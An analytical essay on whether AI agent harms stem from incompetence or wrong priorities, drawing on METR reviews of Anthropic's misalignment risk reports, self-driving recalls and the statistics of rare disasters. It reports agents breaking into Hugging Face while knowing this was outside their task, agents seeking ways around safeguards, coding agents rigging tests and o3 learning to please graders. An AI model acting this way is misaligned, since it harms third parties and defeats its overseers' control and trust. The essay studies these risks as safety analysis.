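The premise that future harm will resemble past harm is the weakest of the three, since past systems may have done little deliberate damage only because they weren't capable of more. This premise is important in a recent dispute over Anthropic's models. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

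The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

If that is right, the absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence about the models' priorities. A model that has bad priorities but can't carry out a long, complicated plan leaves much the same record as a model with good priorities. The difference matters only once models can carry out such plans, and by then the earlier record no longer helps predict what they will do.

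A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, also relied partly on the models' limited capability. Models have become much more capable since then. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR's hardest tests no longer set an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

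The October review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. The review didn't rule out misalignment, but it doesn't show that the models have bad priorities either. It shows only that low recorded harm is poor evidence that they don't.

Greater capability could also change the mix of failures. Suppose incompetence now causes 80 units of harm a year and wrong priorities cause 20. With each new generation of models, failures from incompetence become half as common, failures from wrong priorities stay as common, and every failure does three times as much damage because people trust agents with more. After two generations, incompetence and wrong priorities would each cause 180 units of harm a year.

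| Generation | Harm from incompetence | Harm from wrong priorities | Share from wrong priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Next | 120 | 60 | 33% |
| Second | 180 | 180 | 50% |
| Third | 270 | 540 | 67% |

In this example, a researcher who planned three generations of work around today's shares of harm would be preparing for the wrong problem. Harm from incompetence also grows, though, so researchers would still need to work on it.

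Supporters of reliability work can reply that errors may not fall nearly so fast. If errors fall by only 10 percent per generation, wrong priorities would account for about 26 percent of failures after three generations, little more than now. The slow gains that Rabanser and colleagues measured support this reply and are evidence against Google DeepMind's expectation that greater capability and ordinary safety engineering will deal with mistakes. However, their study dates from February 2026, and newer models may have improved faster.

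Wrong priorities might also become rarer as alignment training improves, or more common if training increasingly teaches models to please their graders, as it apparently did with OpenAI's o3. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that slow adoption gives people time to notice either trend. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The reply is right that a gradual start doesn't establish continuity, because we would also expect one if agents became dangerous only above a certain level of ability.

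### Harms too rare for the record

Some harms are so rare that a short record will probably contain none, even if they make up much of the expected harm. Suppose a company's agents cause 10,000 minor accidents a year, each doing 1 unit of harm, and there is also a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that does a million units. Minor accidents and disasters then each account for 10,000 units of expected harm a year. But the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. In that case, minor accidents would make up all of the recorded harm but only half of the expected harm.

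Testing has the same problem. If an agent completes n tasks without a disaster, its disaster rate r could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, found by solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. After 100,000 clean tasks, that limit is 3 in 100,000, so an agent that then did a million tasks a day could cause an average of 30 disasters a day.

For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. To calculate an agent's safety, they multiply its chance of breaking a rule by the severity of the harm and subtract the result from 1. An agent that does the worst possible harm in 1 percent of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, which would look excellent when averaged with other scores.

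An agent with the wrong goal may look for ways around safeguards, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, while safeguards usually stop an agent that is only mistaken. This is a reason to expect wrong priorities to cause a larger share of severe harm than of minor harm, though the four injury cases in the driving record are too few to test it. A mistaken agent could still cause a disaster, for example by misreading a sensor at a power station, so none of this shows that disasters come mostly from wrong priorities.

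A better reply for supporters is that disasters often follow near misses, which can appear in the data if somebody looks for them. Anthropic's searches show that this is possible but difficult. The company first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three of its four break-ins. It didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, because the first search had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. A wider search then covered 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A random sample would have missed four cases out of 481 million, and they had done too little damage to rank high by harm.

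### Why the share of harm is a poor guide

Researchers should divide their effort according to how much harm another month of work would prevent, even if they have a perfect record of how much harm each kind of failure causes. Suppose incompetence causes 80 units of harm and wrong priorities cause 20. If a month of work on perception would cut the harm from incompetence by 1 percent, it would prevent 0.8 units. If a month of work on priorities would cut the harm from wrong priorities by 10 percent, it would prevent 2 units. The work on priorities would do more good, even though wrong priorities cause a quarter as much harm as incompetence.

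The share of harm that comes from wrong priorities still matters, because it determines how effective work on priorities has to be compared with work on incompetence. Let v be that share, and assume the rest comes from incompetence, with no overlap. Work on priorities prevents more harm if the percentage it cuts from its share is more than (1 − v)/v times the percentage that the same effort would cut from incompetence. To break even, it has to be nine times as effective if the share is 10 percent, twice as effective if the share is a third, and only two-thirds as effective if the share is 60 percent. The driving record is consistent with any share in that range, so the choice between them could easily depend on estimates of how effective each kind of work is.

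An extra person may prevent more harm by working on priorities than on incompetence, partly because companies already pay for much of the work on incompetence. A company whose robotaxis hit things loses customers and permits, and Cruise and Waymo both began updating their cars within ten days of the bus and pickup crashes. Suppose 80 units of harm remain from incompetence and 20 from wrong priorities, with 400 engineers already working on incompetence and 20 on priorities. If an extra person removes harm equal to the amount left divided by the number of people already working on it, they would remove 0.2 units (80/400) by working on incompetence and 1 unit (20/20) by working on priorities.

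Companies have less reason to fix an AI's priorities when those priorities please customers but endanger other people. A self-driving car that hurries gets its rider there sooner but puts pedestrians, who have no contract with the company, at greater risk. A coding agent's user may also be pleased that the tests pass and never learn that the agent rigged them.

Commercial pressure doesn't reliably fix incompetence either. Nearly two years after Tesla started work on better warnings for blinded cameras, NHTSA still didn't know which cars had the update. If reliability barely improved while customers were asking for it, customer demand may not be enough. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety because they can't risk falling behind. If so, work on values and work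 on competence are both underfunded. Companies do also fix some bad priorities. Waymo fixed the one behind its school bus violations in about eight weeks, though by then it had received citations and NHTSA was investigating.

The 10 percent in the example is the hardest number to defend. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training changed a model's tendencies or only taught it to do well on the tests. A month of work that seems to reduce value failures by 10 percent might not reduce them at all. Researchers can estimate the benefit of better pedestrian detection far more accurately.

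This uncertainty is a good reason to put some of the effort into measurement, such as experiments that change what a model believes its grader wants. It's a much weaker reason to abandon the problem, because nobody will learn how effective the work can be without doing some of it. It would make sense for companies to pay for most reliability work from product revenue, and for independent alignment researchers to focus on model priorities that companies have little reason to fix and on how to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

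### Measures that fit the known failures

Some precautions are worth taking whichever kind of failure is more common. The easiest is for a company to write down which of a system's goals takes priority when two conflict, and then test each ranking. Waymo's cars would not have committed the violations that led to its recall if they had a tested rule to stay stopped for a school bus even when blocking other vehicles. A rule to wait for remote staff after hitting something unidentified would probably have kept the Cruise car from dragging a pedestrian.

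The number of pairs to rank grows quickly with the number of goals. Twenty goals form 190 pairs, and each pair needs its own test scenarios. Some goals can't be strictly ranked, because a car that put any reduction in risk ahead of any delay would never leave the depot. For those goals, the company has to specify a trade-off, such as how many seconds of delay the car should accept to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of hitting someone. Written rules are also less effective for agents that learned their priorities in training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and went ahead. Using software to block a forbidden action is safer than instructing an agent not to take it.

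The school bus failures showed that companies should also retest priorities whenever they change another component. Replaying ordinary drives with the old software would probably not have exposed Waymo's bad ranking, because the old forecasts rarely triggered it. Engineers could instead test the full range of possible forecasts. With the invented penalties used earlier, 100 for blocking a priority vehicle and 20 for passing the bus, the car passes the bus whenever its estimated chance of blocking one exceeds 20 percent. A test at 30 percent would have revealed this even if the old software never gave an estimate above 5 percent.

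These tests take time, and delaying an update can be dangerous. If an update would prevent one crash a month, delaying it by a week would lead to about 0.25 more crashes on average. The tests also miss any conflict that nobody thought to include. An end-to-end model has no separate forecast to vary, so engineers would have to alter its camera images instead. For a language-model agent, the equivalent is to repeat the tests whenever the model changes or the agent gets a new tool.

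A planner that used the uncertainty its perception software reports would have prevented the simulated OpenPilot crash and might have slowed Uber's car in Tempe seconds earlier. But it would also brake more often when there was no need.

This measure works only if the stated uncertainty is accurate. It would not have helped the Zoox robotaxi that made an "inaccurately confident" forecast about a car leaving a driveway. It also doesn't help when a system estimates the risk correctly but accepts too much of it. Having an agent ask its user whenever it is unsure also depends on accurate uncertainty, because the agent won't ask about an ambiguity it doesn't detect. METR found that Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult tasks.

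Human helpers need checking too, as the remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus in Austin showed. With the figures used for that case (a 90 percent estimate from the car and a 2 percent error rate for assistants), one "No" still left a 15.5 percent chance that the bus's signals were active. If the car needs the same answer from two assistants working independently, the chance after two "No" answers is

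(0.9 × 0.02²) / (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.98²) ≈ 0.004

That reduces the expected penalty for driving on from about 155 to about 4. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two people watching the same blurred video tend to make the same mistake. The company would also need more staff, and the car would block the road for longer. A second opinion doesn't help if the car acts before getting a first one, as the Cruise car did when it moved off almost immediately after hitting the pedestrian. If the helper is a supervisor in the car, a camera that sounds an alarm when they look away would be more useful, and might have prevented the Tempe crash.

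Finally, regulators could add a field for wrong priorities to incident forms. The company would have to state which goal the system put first, as well as what it identified and what risk it estimated. This might prevent a repeat of a failure, though not the first of its kind. Waymo's July 2026 recall over freeway construction zones did not establish the cause, and its cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. NHTSA would have had a better chance of finding out which repair was still missing if it had required Waymo to state, for each earlier incident, whether the car recognized the zone.

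Filling in the field would take engineers' time, and for an end-to-end model the only honest answer might be "unknown". Companies would also worry that their answers could be used against them in lawsuits. NHTSA could keep the answers confidential at first, as it already does with parts of its crash reports, but the public would then learn less. A company's first explanation may also be wrong, as Anthropic's letter to Congress was, so regulators would need the system's logs and the power to make companies correct the form. The field would still miss priorities that a company chose deliberately but that have not yet caused a reportable incident.
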